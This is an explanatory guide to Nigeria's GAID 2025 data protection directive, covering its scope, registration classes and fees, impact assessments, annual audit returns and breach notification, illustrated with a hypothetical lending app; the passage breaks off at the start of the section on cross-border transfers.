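# Nigeria's General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025: What It Requires of Those Who Process Personal Data

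## What the directive is, when it took effect and whom it binds

The *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025* (2025) is the detailed rulebook for data protection in Nigeria. The country's privacy regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), issued it on 20 March 2025 to tell organisations how to carry out a statute that was then almost two years old. It has 52 articles and ten schedules, covering subjects from cookie banners to artificial intelligence.

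The statute is the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), which came into force on 12 June 2023 and created the Commission. Its vocabulary resembles that of European privacy law. Personal data is information about an identifiable individual, called the data subject. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, including storing it.

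Before the Act, the main general rules were in the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation 2019 (NDPR), issued by the National Information Technology Development Agency. They stayed in force after the Act passed because its section 64(2)(f) preserved the agency's existing rules until they expired or the Commission replaced them. The law firm Templars, in *Navigating the New Data Protection Regime* (2023), reasoned that even the old list of more than 40 countries with adequate privacy laws would stay valid until the new regulator changed it. Organisations therefore had to follow both the Act and the Regulation for nearly two years.

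Suppose a company based in Lagos runs a lending app with 60,000 borrowers, keeps their data on servers abroad, and uses an automated model to score each applicant's credit. The company is a controller because it decides what data to collect and why. The foreign firm that hosts the servers is its processor.

### What a violation can cost

After an investigation, the Commission can order an organisation to remedy a violation, compensate the people harmed, account for the profits or pay a penalty. Section 48 of the Act caps the penalty at the greater of N10 million (naira) and 2% of the previous year's gross revenue for a controller or processor "of major importance", which roughly means one large or significant enough to have to register. For everyone else, the cap is the greater of N2 million and 2% of that revenue. Once revenue passes N500 million, 2% of it exceeds N10 million, so the two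 caps are identical. If the lending app took in N2 billion last year, its cap is N40 million.

The accounting firm KPMG, in *President Signs the Nigerian Data Protection Bill 2023 into Law* (2023), thought these penalties seemed stiffer than those in the 2019 Regulation. They are stiffer for small operators. The old rules set penalties of 2% or N10 million for breaches involving more than 10,000 people, and 1% or N2 million for smaller ones. A health centre with 900 patients has therefore moved from the lower band to the higher. A breach affecting all 60,000 of the app's borrowers would already have fallen in the 2% band.

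Ignoring a compliance order is also a crime, punishable by a fine up to the same caps, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company commits an offence, its principal officers are also liable unless they can prove that they did not consent to it or connive in it, and that they took care to prevent it.

### How much legal weight the directive has

The Commission opens the directive by citing as its authority section 37 of the Constitution, which protects privacy, and sections 1(a), 6(c), 61 and 62 of the Act. The main support comes from section 6(c), which lets the Commission issue "regulations, rules, directives and guidance", and section 61, which lets it make regulations on matters such as compliance returns and fees. Section 1(a) only states an objective. Section 62 is mostly limited to the Commission's internal affairs (its conduct of business, budget and governance code), though it has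 a general clause about other matters relevant to the Commission's operations.

The distinction could matter in a dispute because the Commission can punish violations of both the Act and "subsidiary legislation" made under it. If the directive counts as subsidiary legislation, ignoring it is punishable in itself. If a court treated parts of it as guidance, the Commission would have to show that the organisation had also broken a section of the Act. A compliance officer should assume that the directive is subsidiary legislation.

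Whatever its exact status, the directive ranks below the Act. Under Article 3(2), the Act prevails wherever the two conflict, as they do in places. The directive also gives way to any later regulation or directive that the Commission issues to supplement it (Article 50). The Act overrides any other law on personal data that is inconsistent with it.

Article 52 defines "may" differently from its usual legal sense of permission. Where an obligation is concerned, the word "does not imply that the obligation is merely advisory", so an organisation that skips a step because the directive uses "may" is taking a risk. Some uses of the word still offer a real choice. Under Article 11, for example, the data protection officer "may be a member of staff" or an outside contractor. The sensible test is whether the sentence concerns a duty or an option for meeting one.

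### March or September 2025?

A draft appeared in 2024, and the final text followed on 20 March 2025. Most accounts say it took effect six months later. Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology rules lists it as adopted on 20 March and in force on 19 September, in the entry *Registration as a data controller or data processor of major importance requirement*. The law firm AELEX told clients on 19 September that the directive "officially takes effect today", in *The Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive 2025* (2025).

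The directive does not state the September date on which it took effect. It has no commencement clause, and the signature page carries only the March date. KPMG traces 19 September to a newsletter from the Commission. Six months counted from 20 March end on that day, so the Commission presumably meant to allow a transition period.

Under Article 3(3), the Commission is to stop applying the 2019 Regulation upon "the issuance of the GAID". At least one deadline, for assessing the risks of processing already under way, also runs from the date of issue.

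Lawyers disagree about whether the old Regulation still applied during the six months in between. In April 2025 Templars, in *NDPC Issues the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* (2025), read Article 3(3) literally, to mean that the Regulation ceased to apply when the directive was issued. Six days later Banwo & Ighodalo, in *Synoptic Analysis of the Nigeria Data Protection Act* (2025), wrote that the Act and the directive would be the two main laws from 19 September, though the note also gives 14 September at one point, evidently a slip. The firm's later client letter, *Are You GAID 2025 Ready?* (2025), said explicitly that the old Regulation would cease to apply only from the September date. A guide on the legal website Mondaq, *Navigating the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive*, attributes the September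 changeover to Article 3(3), which contains no such date. Advocaat Law Practice's *What You Should Know About the New Data Protection Compliance Audit Regime* mistakenly puts the issuance itself in September, which would leave no gap between the two dates.

Both main readings have problems. If the old Regulation ended in March and the directive took effect in September, the Act went six months without most of its detailed rules, and it is hard to believe that the Commission wanted that gap. If nothing in the directive took effect until September, Article 3(3) didn't either, and the old Regulation remained in force until then. The second reading avoids the gap, but it depends on a date that isn't in the text and fits poorly with the words "upon the issuance".

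The choice affects whether actions taken under the old rules remain valid. Article 3(3) protects anything done under the Regulation "prior to the issuance" of the directive, and Templars concludes from this that audit returns filed before then remain valid. Banwo & Ighodalo paraphrase the clause as protecting actions before the directive's "implementation". A return filed under the old rules in May 2025 would be protected under that paraphrase but not under the actual wording. The danger is probably slight, since the Act applied throughout and the Commission would find it hard to justify punishing anyone for confusion it had caused. The point does not matter for anything done after 19 September 2025.

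### Whose data, and which organisations

Under section 2(2) of the Act, an organisation must comply if it is domiciled, resident or operating in Nigeria, if the processing happens in Nigeria, or if it processes the data of someone in Nigeria. The lending app meets the first condition. If its founders ran it from Nairobi, on servers in Ireland, it would still meet the third condition.

Article 1(4) of the directive lists the people entitled to the Act's protection. Templars observed that it "appears to have expanded" the Act's reach to foreign organisations, but the expansion looks smaller than that suggests. The Act already protected people inside Nigeria, whatever their nationality or migration status. It also covered people abroad whose data someone sends to Nigeria, because the processing then happens there.

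The next category is people whose data merely passes through Nigeria. The directive requires the sender to keep this data confidential, intact and available. But section 65 of the Act excludes the "mere transit of data originating outside Nigeria" from "processing". This is a direct conflict, so the Act prevails, and little or nothing seems to remain of the duty for data that originated abroad.

The Act covers Nigerian citizens outside the country if a Lagos company holds their data. If a foreign company holds the data and none of it is processed in Nigeria, Article 1(4) limits the company's obligation to what mutual legal assistance arrangements and international law provide. A Nigerian in Toronto with a complaint against a Canadian shop gains little beyond the chance that the Commission will ask the Canadian authorities for help.

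Article 8(2), which Templars did not discuss, gives a better reason to say that the directive widens the Act. Only controllers and processors "domiciled, resident in, or operating in Nigeria" can be of major importance and so have to register. The Act plainly envisages foreign organisations that process the data of people in Nigeria without operating there. Under Article 8(2), however, "operating in Nigeria" includes targeting a data subject in Nigeria from abroad. The Nairobi version of the app, advertising loans to people in Lagos, would therefore have to register and would face the N10 million cap. This is a defensible reading of "operating", since a business that seeks out Nigerian customers is, in an ordinary sense, doing business in Nigeria. But it fits poorly with Article 1(2), which a foreign company contesting registration would cite first, because there the Commission treats targeting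 as a mark of organisations that are not domiciled in Nigeria and come under the Act's last condition.

### What the exemptions leave in place

The Act relaxes many duties when competent authorities process data for criminal justice, public health emergencies or national security, and when data is processed for journalism, the arts or legal claims. Under Article 5 of the directive, even exempt processing must follow the data protection principles and have a lawful basis. The organisation must still have a data protection officer, report breaches and respect data subjects' rights. Most of this repeats section 3(2) of the Act. If the lending app sues a borrower who hasn't repaid, it can rely on the exemption for legal claims, but it must still secure the file and report a leak.

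Section 3(1) of the Act exempts processing for purely personal or household purposes, provided that it doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy. Read literally, Article 5(2) of the directive would apply the minimum duties to household processing too, including the duty to appoint a data protection officer. The Act prevails over the directive, so the exemption stands.

The Act's proviso gives more support to Article 6, which makes individuals accountable for conduct that puts other people's privacy at risk. The first item it lists is giving an app access to the contacts on one's phone. Mondaq's *GAID 2025 Unpacked* counts this among the directive's important changes. For example, a borrower who lets a lending app read their contact list exposes the numbers of friends and relatives who never applied for a loan. Under Article 6, the borrower is accountable for that, and the app remains accountable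 for what it does with the numbers.

### Registration and its three classes

The Act requires controllers and processors of major importance to register but leaves the Commission to define that category. According to IAPP's *Nigeria's DPA Moves Towards Improved Regulatory Enforcement*, the statutory deadline passed in December 2023, before the Commission had done so. The Commission issued a definition in a guidance notice in February 2024. The notice was so broad that a lawyer responded in DNL Legal and Style with an article titled "We are all controllers and processors of major importance".

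In *Ijege v NDPC*, decided on 22 November 2024, the Federal High Court partly agreed and struck out several parts of the notice, as Templars reported in *Privacy and Compliance* (2024). One part required anyone who owed a data subject a duty of confidence to register, which the judge thought would cover practically every citizen. The court also held that the Commission had to name the bodies it exempted. The Commission revised the notice on 19 December 2024 and reproduced it in the directive as Schedule 7. The revised notice omits the confidentiality test and lists exempt bodies.

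The net is still wide. An organisation with a filing system is of major importance if it processes the data of more than 200 people in six months, or if it works in one of thirteen sectors, including education, health, finance, hospitality and e-commerce. The sectors have no minimum size. Schedule 7 then sorts organisations into three classes:

| Class | People whose data it processes in six months | Also included by type | Registration fee |
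|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-High Level | Over 5,000 | Commercial banks, telecoms, insurers, oil and gas companies, multinationals, payment gateways, fintechs | N250,000 |
| Extra-High Level | Over 1,000 but under 5,000 | Government ministries and agencies, microfinance banks, universities, larger hospitals, mortgage banks | N100,000 |
| Ordinary-High Level | Over 200 but under 1,000 | Schools, primary health centres, independent laboratories, hotels with fewer than 50 suites | N10,000 |

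An organisation can also fall into a class if it meets any four of a set of factors, such as handling sensitive data, relying on outside servers and having substantial cross-border data flows. Organisations in the two upper classes register once and then file an audit return every year, for a separate fee, while those in the lowest class renew their registration every year instead.

The lending app is Ultra-High Level on two separate grounds, because it is a fintech and because it has far more than 5,000 borrowers. It pays N250,000 to register, plus N5,000 for each processor it engages in a twelve-month period, including the foreign hosting company. If it moves to a new host within the year, it doesn't pay the N5,000 again. It must also tell the Commission within 60 days if what it declared changes significantly.

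Some traders and artisans, such as artisans who keep little more than customers' contact details and receipts, are not of major importance. Neither are groups of friends or professionals on social media. Community and faith-based organisations, foreign embassies, judicial bodies and multigovernmental organisations can be of major importance. Banwo & Ighodalo list both groups as exempt from registration, which is true in practice, but a large church that doesn't have to register still has to comply with the Act, and the higher penalty cap applies to it.

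After Ijege, the notice was challenged again in *Harunna v NDPC*, where the applicant asked the Federal High Court to declare that point-of-sale agents, who handle card payments and cash withdrawals from kiosks and shops, are not of major importance. The court dismissed the case. *Nigerian Court Upholds NDPC Data Registration Requirements* (Canice), which relies on a statement by the Commission's own head of legal, reports that the court found the Commission had acted within its powers in designating even the Ordinary-High Level class. The ruling seems to date from 2026, since *Nigeria's Data Privacy Moment* (Braimah, 2026) calls it the year's most consequential technology ruling. The two judgments are compatible, because the Commission can decide who is of major importance as long as it relies on the grounds in section 65: numbers of people, or significance to Nigeria's economy, society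 or security.

In October 2026 Vincent Olatunji, who heads the Commission, said that the year's registrations and audit filings were below 5% of the expected level, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*. Part of that shortfall may come from the definition, because the expected number is very large if nearly every school, guesthouse and online shop ought to register.

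### The data protection officer

Under Article 7(i), a controller or processor of major importance must also designate a data protection officer to oversee its compliance. Banwo & Ighodalo write at one point that every controller needs one, but their own summary of the article limits the duty to those of major importance. Government bodies have been slow to appoint officers. In August 2026 Nigeria ordered all federal ministries, departments and agencies to do so, as Diarra (2026) reported in *Nigeria Forces Every Government Agency to Appoint a Data Protection Officer*. They already had this duty because Schedule 7 placed them in the Extra-High Level class.

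Articles 11 to 14 are meant to give the officer some independence. The organisation publishes the officer's contact details, provides resources and training, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The officer reports directly to management and writes a report every six months on matters such as lawful bases, complaints, security and transfers abroad. The report stays internal until a Data Protection Compliance Organisation (DPCO), a firm the Commission licenses to audit others, checks it during the annual audit. The Commission also assesses officers' credentials each year and can refuse to verify an officer whose evidence of training isn't credible.

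The officer may hold another post if it creates no conflict of interest. At the lending app, this probably rules out the head of credit scoring, who would be assessing their own model.

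## How to carry out an impact assessment and file the annual audit return

Much of the data protection officer's work goes into two documents. The Data Privacy Impact Assessment (DPIA) is a written study of the risks that a particular use of personal data poses to people. The Compliance Audit Return (CAR) is an annual account of all of an organisation's handling of personal data. An organisation that is too small to have to file the return may still have to file an assessment.

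### When an assessment is due

Section 28 of the Act requires an assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk because of its nature, scope, context and purposes. The organisation has to judge this itself. A bakery that keeps its staff's phone numbers and pay records would probably decide it needs no assessment.

In Article 28(3) of the directive, the NDPC leaves organisations much less to judge by listing 15 circumstances in which they must carry out and file an assessment. Six are kinds of processing that sound risky: scoring people, automated decisions with significant effects, systematic monitoring, and processing that involves sensitive or highly personal data, vulnerable people, or innovative technology that may threaten privacy. Five are lines of business, namely health care, e-commerce, hospitality, education involving student records, and financial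 services through digital devices. The other four are surveillance cameras in places open to the public, software for communicating with data subjects, laws or policies that require the processing of the public's data, and any transfer of data abroad.

None of the five lines of business has a minimum size, and Article 28(3) isn't confined to organisations of major importance. A guesthouse with six rooms is covered, and so is the bakery if it sells cakes online or its email provider stores messages in Ireland.

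The guesthouse can obey both the directive's list and the Act's risk test. It could argue that the Act prevails over the directive and requires an assessment only for likely high risk, but section 28 doesn't prohibit the Commission from requiring assessments in other cases, and the Commission has the power to issue directives. The Commission can also defend the list as its own judgement about where high risk is likely. This seems the better argument, though it would look weakest if the Commission tried to punish a guesthouse for failing to assess a paper register of twelve guests.

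*From principles to practice*, by the data protection lawyer Anigbogu, describes the items on the list as "certain high-risk activities" and doesn't treat the list as a problem. For sensitive data, it mentions only "large-scale" processing, whereas Article 28(3) of the directive applies whenever such data is involved. An employer that keeps medical certificates for ten staff could read the summary and wrongly conclude that it has nothing to file.

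The lending app meets at least six of the 15 conditions. It scores people, makes automated loan decisions, deals with borrowers in financial difficulty, offers a financial service by phone, communicates with customers through software and sends their data abroad.

### The deadlines

An organisation must submit the assessment before it starts processing. For processing already under way, the deadlines were counted from the day the Commission issued the directive. Anyone using software to process sensitive data had four months, until 20 July 2025. Organisations whose processing began before the Act and the directive came into force had six months, until about the time the directive took effect.

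If the lending app had launched in 2022, its deadline would have been September 2025. If it also used face recognition to check applicants' identities, the July deadline would have applied instead, because biometric data of that kind is sensitive.

The July deadline is odd because it fell two months before the directive took effect. NDPC's *Nigeria Data Protection Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the six months after issuance as a "grace period" and confirms that the directive came into force on 19 September. On that account, a company that missed the July date had not yet broken a binding rule, but it was overdue as soon as the grace period ended. The grace period did not cover duties under the Act itself, so a company that began high-risk processing in 2024 should have had an assessment from the start.

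### Filling in the template

The assessment must follow the template in Schedule 4, which has ten parts. In each part, the organisation sets out the facts, states whether the information is adequate, gives reasons and, where applicable, enters a score from 1 to 10, with higher scores being better. The table shows what the form might look like for the lending app, using invented scores.

| Part | What the lending app might write | Score |
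|---|---|---|
| General background | The company makes short-term loans and uses a model to score applicants | 9 |
| Nature of the processing | The model scores 60,000 borrowers from bank statements, repayment records and phone contacts; a foreign firm hosts the data | 8 |
| Lawful basis and context | Contract for the loan, consent for the automated decision | 7 |
| Necessity and proportionality | The model needs bank and repayment records; the company cannot show that it needs contact lists | 3 |
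| Consultation | The company surveyed 300 borrowers and interviewed its engineers and the hosting firm | 6 |
| Vulnerabilities | Many borrowers are short of money or new to digital services; complaints take three weeks to resolve | 4 |
| Disparate outcomes | The model may turn away people who would have repaid; the company has not yet tested for this | 3 |
| Transfer abroad | The host country, the legal ground for the transfer and borrowers' remedies there | 5 |
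| Principles and rights | Borrowers can correct their data but struggle to get a person to review a refusal | 5 |
| Mitigation | Stop reading contact lists, add human review, speed up complaints and test the model in a sandbox | 8 |

Under "necessity", the company must say which alternatives it considered and why they wouldn't work. The contact lists are hard to defend on this point. Under "consultation", the template lists the Commission as a stakeholder, along with the data subjects and the company's managers. Under "vulnerabilities", the company must consider the factors in Schedule 6, such as age, health, disability, financial difficulty and lack of digital literacy. It must also allow for borrowers' own carelessness.

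In most parts of the template, the instructions tie a low score to missing information, so a dangerous but well-documented scheme could score well. In the part on vulnerabilities, actual weaknesses also lower the score. The app's scores add up to 58 out of 100, but this total has no defined meaning because the template has no pass mark, weighting or rule for turning scores into a verdict.

The company must also rate the likelihood of harm as remote, possible or probable. These ratings depend mostly on how easily someone could get at the data. A risk is remote only if the data includes no "decisive credential", such as a password that gives access to a bank account. Data limited to names and contact details, for example, carries a remote risk. A risk is possible if the data includes such a credential but nobody could reach it without extraordinary measures. It is probable if someone could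 reach the data with existing software or through a routine legal demand. Read literally, that last description fits nearly every database connected to the internet. The scale also suits leaks much better than bad decisions. If the model wrongly refuses a loan, the borrower suffers harm even though no data has leaked.

Severity is low if the processing involves no sensitive data and doesn't threaten anyone's life or livelihood. It is moderate if the data is sensitive or someone could lose a small part of their valuables. It is grave if the processing involves sensitive data and decisive credentials and someone could lose their life or much of their livelihood. The app holds face scans and login details, and a thief with both could take out loans in a customer's name. The cautious answers are therefore "probable" and "grave".

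Finally, the company chooses one of three verdicts: go ahead, modify or stop. The wording of the verdicts is a better guide than the scores. "Go ahead" is for processing whose risk is remote, which isn't true of the app. "Stop" is for processing that appears unnecessary and disproportionate, which doesn't fit because lenders need some check on whether people can repay. The company is left with "modify", which allows the processing subject to fundamental changes. It would have to stop reading contact lists and start letting borrowers ask for a human decision. It must also choose how often to review the assessment, from monthly to once in the lifetime of the processing, and give reasons. If it retrains the model every three months, a quarterly review makes sense.

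The directive's templates specify what an assessment must contain, and Anigbogu thinks they reduce ambiguity. But two honest officers could give the app the same scores and still reach different conclusions.

### Who signs, and what happens if nobody does

A data protection officer accredited by the Commission must vet and sign the assessment. Article 28 doesn't require the officer to be someone other than the author, so in a small company the officer may be checking their own work. If the six-room guesthouse falls outside the class of major importance, it may have no officer and would have to hire one for the assessment. Accredited officers are scarce. The Commission's annual report lists 7,000 verified officers in 2025, up from 2,888 the year before, and 38,661 registered organisations. An outside officer can serve several clients, but there is only one officer for every five or six registered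 organisations, not counting any business that needs an assessment but doesn't have to register.

Article 28 has no approval step or waiting period, so an organisation can normally start processing once it has submitted the assessment. But Anigbogu notes that the organisation must consult the Commission first if serious risks remain after it has done what it can to reduce them. It then reports the outcome of the assessment in its next audit return.

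Under Article 48, submitting an assessment also counts as prima facie evidence of good faith in a later dispute, and the Commission treats it as partial cooperation when it considers a penalty. But it doesn't answer a specific complaint. If a borrower shows that the app leaked a file, the company still needs evidence of how it secured that file.

An organisation that fails or refuses to carry out an assessment, or does it negligently, risks a restriction on all its public-facing platforms that need personal data. For many online companies, this is a worse threat than the fine. A hotel might lose online bookings for a while, but the lending app would have to stop lending because it has no other way to do business.

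It is unclear how often the Commission uses this power. In its annual report, it lists missing assessments among twelve main enforcement concerns, but doesn't say how many cases there were or name any offenders. It describes its approach as "restorative rather than punitive", which suggests that a company would usually first get a warning or an order to put things right. This is limited reassurance for lenders, because the Commission singles out credit scoring in the same list as an area where companies often make decisions without human involvement.

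### The annual audit return

Every controller and processor is expected to audit its own compliance within 15 months of starting business, and then every year. Only the two upper registration classes have to send the results to the Commission. Article 10(6), read alone, would require every organisation of major importance to file a return, including village schools, but Article 7(c) limits the duty to the upper two classes, and Schedule 10 sets no filing fee for the lowest.

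An organisation established before 12 June 2023 must file by 31 March each year. One established later must file its first return within 15 months and then file annually. For example, a company founded on 1 September 2025 would have to file its first return by 1 December 2026. Article 10(8) gives no date for the second return, but Article 7(c) requires everyone in the upper classes to file by 31 March. The safe course is to file again by 31 March 2027, only four months after the first return.

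Organisations normally can't file the audit return themselves and must hire a licensed compliance firm (DPCO) to submit it through an online portal. Templars' *Client Alert Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2026) lists the five areas the audit covers: governance, data security, accountability and risk, transfers abroad, and outside processors.

The form in Schedule 2 consists mainly of yes-or-no questions and statements to select. Under governance, the lending app gives its registration number, its officer's training record and its lawful bases for processing. Under accountability, it reports how many complaints, access requests and breaches it had, and whether it told the Commission about breaches within 72 hours. It then names the countries it sends data to and its legal grounds for doing so. The last part covers the hosting company, including whether there is a written contract and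 the host deletes the data when the contract ends.

An organisation that selects some of the available statements admits to a failing, such as that staff may reach the database "even when they are not specifically authorised". The security rating "above average" means that controls crucial to protecting sensitive or financial data may be missing or inadequate. A lender that selects it out of modesty is therefore telling its regulator that it may not properly protect its customers' financial data.

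The licensed firm is supposed to catch false answers, but its independence is limited because the client pays it. The form also has a field for recording whether the firm advised the client on its lawful basis, so the firm may be checking its own advice.

In a survey of these firms published in the annual report, 36.6% of respondents ranked regulatory complexity as the top challenge in their sector, and 34.6% ranked the lack of sector-specific guidelines first. Nearly all the percentages in the survey's table are multiples of one twenty-sixth, which suggests that only about 26 of the country's 306 licensed firms answered.

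### What the return costs

Schedule 10 sets the filing fee by class and number of data subjects:

| Class | Data subjects | Filing fee |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-High Level | 50,000 and above | N1,000,000 |
| Ultra-High Level | 25,000–49,999 | N750,000 |
| Ultra-High Level | Below 25,000 | N500,000 |
| Extra-High Level | 10,000 and above | N250,000 |
| Extra-High Level | 2,500–5,000 | N200,000 |
| Extra-High Level | Below 2,500 | N100,000 |

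The lending app is Ultra-High Level and has 60,000 borrowers, so it pays N1,000,000. If it files late, it owes another 50%, for a total of N1,500,000. The surcharge is the same whether the return is one day or six months late. The licensed firm charges a separate fee, which Schedule 10 doesn't regulate.

The table gives no fee for an Extra-High Level organisation with, say, 7,000 data subjects. Universities, ministries and microfinance banks probably stay in the Extra-High class whatever their size, because Schedule 7 names them there. Otherwise, the class's fee band for 10,000 data subjects and above would have no purpose, since any organisation with more than 5,000 would belong in the Ultra-High class. On that reading, a university with 20,000 students pays N250,000, rather than the N500,000 it would pay in the Ultra-High class.

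An organisation that can't pay may ask the Commission to review the fee under Article 51, on grounds such as bankruptcy, court proceedings or dire humanitarian conditions. It must support the request with an affidavit, and the Commission has 45 days to respond.

Organisations that file late or not at all may face more than the surcharge. In August 2025 the Commission sent compliance notices to organisations in several sectors, according to Jones Day's *Nigeria Launches Investigations Into Noncompliance With Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023* (2025). These organisations had 21 days to produce evidence of their 2024 audit returns, registration, data protection officer and security measures. Those that didn't comply faced enforcement orders, fines or prosecution.

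### How many organisations file

The Commission's annual report lists 3,451 audit returns for 2022–2023, 4,691 for 2023–2024 and 3,327 for 2024–2025. Returns fell 29% in the latest period, yet in the preface Olatunji, the Commission's head, writes of "significant growth in data protection compliance filings". Olatunji may have meant registrations, which grew from 36,052 to 38,661.

The report's breakdown by sector covers only 2,224 returns, and the Commission doesn't explain what happened to the other 1,103. Of the 2,224, finance filed 897, technology 385 and health 178. The public sector filed 42, a poor showing given that all ministries, departments and agencies belong to a class that must file.

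The 3,327 returns equal about 9% of the 38,661 registrations, but this isn't a compliance rate, because many of the registered organisations may be in the lowest class, which files no return. The report doesn't give the numbers in each class.

Olatunji's October 2026 statement that filings and registrations were below 5% of the expected level is even harder to interpret. In an interview that the newspaper BusinessDay published on 26 October, and EconoTimes summarised the same day, Olatunji reported 41,000 audit filings and registrations in 2026, against 630 in the Commission's first year. If 41,000 is less than 5% of the expected level, the Commission must expect more than 820,000. The interview didn't include the basis for that expectation or separate figures for filings and registrations.

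The 630 is probably a count of registrations alone, because the news site TechCabal had earlier reported 630 registered data processors "at inception". The 41,000 looks like a running total, since it is only slightly above the 38,661 organisations registered by 2025. If so, "below 5%" mostly measures how few organisations have registered, rather than how many of those that owe an audit return file one.

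Two years earlier, at the Act's first anniversary in 2024, the Commission had put compliance at 55% in the private sector and under 20% in the public sector, according to Adesanya in *Private Sector Data Compliance at 55%, Public Sector Yet to Reach 20%*. Registrations have risen since then, so a fall from 55% to below 5% is hard to believe. The Commission was more likely measuring something different in 2024.

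## How to report a breach and send personal data abroad

Sections 40 to 43 of the Act set the rules on breaches and foreign transfers that an organisation must account for in its audit return. The directive repeats most of these rules, but its wording is stricter in two places. A company that followed the directive literally would send notices and consent requests that the law probably doesn't require.

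### What starts the 72-hour clock

Section 65 of the Act defines a breach as a failure of security that leads, or is likely to lead, to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. This includes theft by hackers, accidental deletion of a database, and an employee looking through files without permission.

A controller has 72 hours to notify the Commission after "becoming aware" of a breach that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Neither the Act nor the directive defines awareness. An engineer who notices a strange download might need two days to confirm a theft. But the definition of a breach includes security failures that are only "likely to lead to" disclosure, so the 72 hours may start before the company has proof.

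A processor that suffers a breach must tell the controller "on becoming aware" of it, describe what happened and answer the controller's questions. This duty has no risk threshold, so the processor reports every breach and the controller decides which ones matter. It also has no fixed deadline. The controller's 72 hours should start only when the controller finds out, but under Article 34(3) of the directive controllers are accountable for the "actions or inactions" of the firms they engage. The lending app should therefore write a deadline, perhaps 12 hours, into its contract with the hosting company.

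Article 7(p) of the directive requires controllers to report breaches within 72 hours and omits the risk threshold. Article 33(1) includes the threshold when it quotes the Act, so it presumably still applies. In judging the risk, a controller may consider encryption, the steps it has taken since the breach and the sensitivity of the data. If a thief took an encrypted backup but not the key, a lender could reasonably decide not to notify anyone. It would still have to record the breach, its effects and what it did in response.

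In its annual report for 2025, the NDPC complains that some controllers think they can "arbitrarily dismiss reportable breaches as insignificant". It calls breach reporting a "grey area" and suggests that organisations may fear retribution. Reporting is safer when there is doubt.

### What the notice must contain

Suppose that on the evening of Monday 2 November 2026 an intruder copies a backup of the lending app's database from the foreign host. Article 33(5) lists eight items for the notice to the Commission:

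| Required item | What the lending app might write |
|---|---|
| Circumstances of the loss, access or disclosure | An intruder used a stolen staff password to copy a backup |
| Date or period | 2 November, between 9 and 10 p.m. |
| Personal information involved | Names, phone numbers and loan histories; for some borrowers, face scans and login details |
| Risk of harm | A thief could take out loans in borrowers' names |
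| Number of people at real risk of significant harm | About 20,000, whose face scans and login details were in the backup |
| Steps taken to reduce the risk | Reset all passwords; paused new loans until borrowers confirm their identity |
| Steps taken to tell those affected | Text messages to all borrowers, beginning on 3 November |
| Contact person | The data protection officer |

The Act also requires the report to state, where feasible, the approximate number of people and records involved, which here includes all 60,000 borrowers, not only the 20,000 at serious risk. If the lender doesn't have all the facts by the deadline, it can send what it knows and supply the rest "in phases without undue delay".

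### When to tell the people affected

Under Article 7(q), a controller must notify people immediately if a breach may pose a high risk to their privacy. Article 33(3) also requires immediate notice but doesn't mention high risk. If it were read alone, a clinic would have to notify a patient whose file a receptionist briefly opened by mistake.

Section 40(3) of the Act requires notice to individuals only when high risk is likely, so Article 7(q) is much closer to it than Article 33(3) is. Article 33(3) cites section 40(2), but that subsection is about notifying the Commission. The drafters probably cited the wrong subsection. Article 33(2) explains what high risk means, which would have little purpose if individuals had to be told about every breach.

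The high-risk threshold should apply, because Article 33(3) is written as an application of the Act, and section 40(6) directs the Commission to regulate how controllers inform people "for purposes of subsection (3)", the high-risk rule. A strict regulator could still argue that the Act doesn't forbid extra notices, so a company can obey both the Act and the GAID.

The threshold for high risk is low. Under Article 33(2), a risk is high if the person "may become a victim" of fraud, identity theft or exposure of sensitive data, so the lender's leak easily qualifies.

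The message to borrowers must be in plain language and explain the likely consequences, what the lender is doing, whom to contact and how borrowers can protect themselves. If direct contact would take disproportionate effort, the lender can use widely read media instead. The lender has borrowers' numbers, so it can't use this exception for them. It might be able to use it for the friends and relatives in borrowers' contact lists, if those were in the backup, since there could be millions of them. The Commission can publicise a breach itself if it thinks the lender has done too little.

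### When 72 hours is too long

Article 33(4) requires controllers and processors to tell "all relevant authorities", including the Commission, immediately if this may help contain imminent breaches on a national scale. The duty also applies when containment may be necessary for a sector or even an individual, or when the breach may affect members of the public. Almost any leak of customer data fits that description, so under a literal reading the 72-hour limit would rarely apply.

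A more sensible reading is that the early warning is due when it could help someone limit the damage. In this case, the intruder might use the same method against the host's other clients, so the lender should contact the Commission the same day. A short message should be enough, because Article 33(4) requires "immediate information" and the eight items belong in the formal notice.

| Time | What happens |
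|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, 11 p.m. | The host discovers the intrusion and must tell the lender |
| Tuesday 3 November, 9 a.m. | The host's email reaches the lender, and the lender's 72 hours begin |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | The lender confirms that the backup held face scans and login details; it alerts the Commission and starts texting borrowers |
| Thursday 5 November, 11 p.m. | The deadline if the Commission counts from the host's discovery |
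| Friday 6 November, 9 a.m. | The deadline on the more natural reading of the Act |
| Following weeks | The lender sends any missing facts and completes its breach record |
| 31 March 2027 | The lender's next audit return, which must include the breach, is due |

The lender should aim for Thursday.

### Letting others misuse a platform

A company can also be liable for a privacy breach that someone else commits on its platform. Article 32 requires it to take measures against such misuse. If the Commission says that a person is using the platform to breach privacy or commit an offence under the Act, the company must immediately restrict that person until the investigation ends.

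Suppose the lending app rents its messaging tool to an independent debt collector, who uses it to tell a debtor's relatives about the debt. The lender must suspend the collector's account once the Commission notifies it. If the lender ignores the Commission's directions, Article 32(4) treats it as abetting the breach and holds it accountable as if it had sent the messages itself. If the collector were the lender's agent, the lender would be vicariously liable under section 53 of the Act, with or without a warning.

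The Commission may rely only on credible documents or electronic records when it decides whether a breach of privacy occurred. But the suspension comes before that decision, and Article 32 does not provide for a hearing for the suspended person. Someone who loses their livelihood through a mistaken suspension would have to apply to a court within 30 days for a review of the Commission's order.

### Three routes for sending data abroad

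Section 41 of the Act prohibits transferring personal data out of Nigeria unless the recipient is bound by rules that adequately protect the data or one of the exceptions in section 43 applies. Schedule 5 of the directive accordingly sets out three bases for a transfer: an adequacy decision, an approved transfer instrument or another legal ground.

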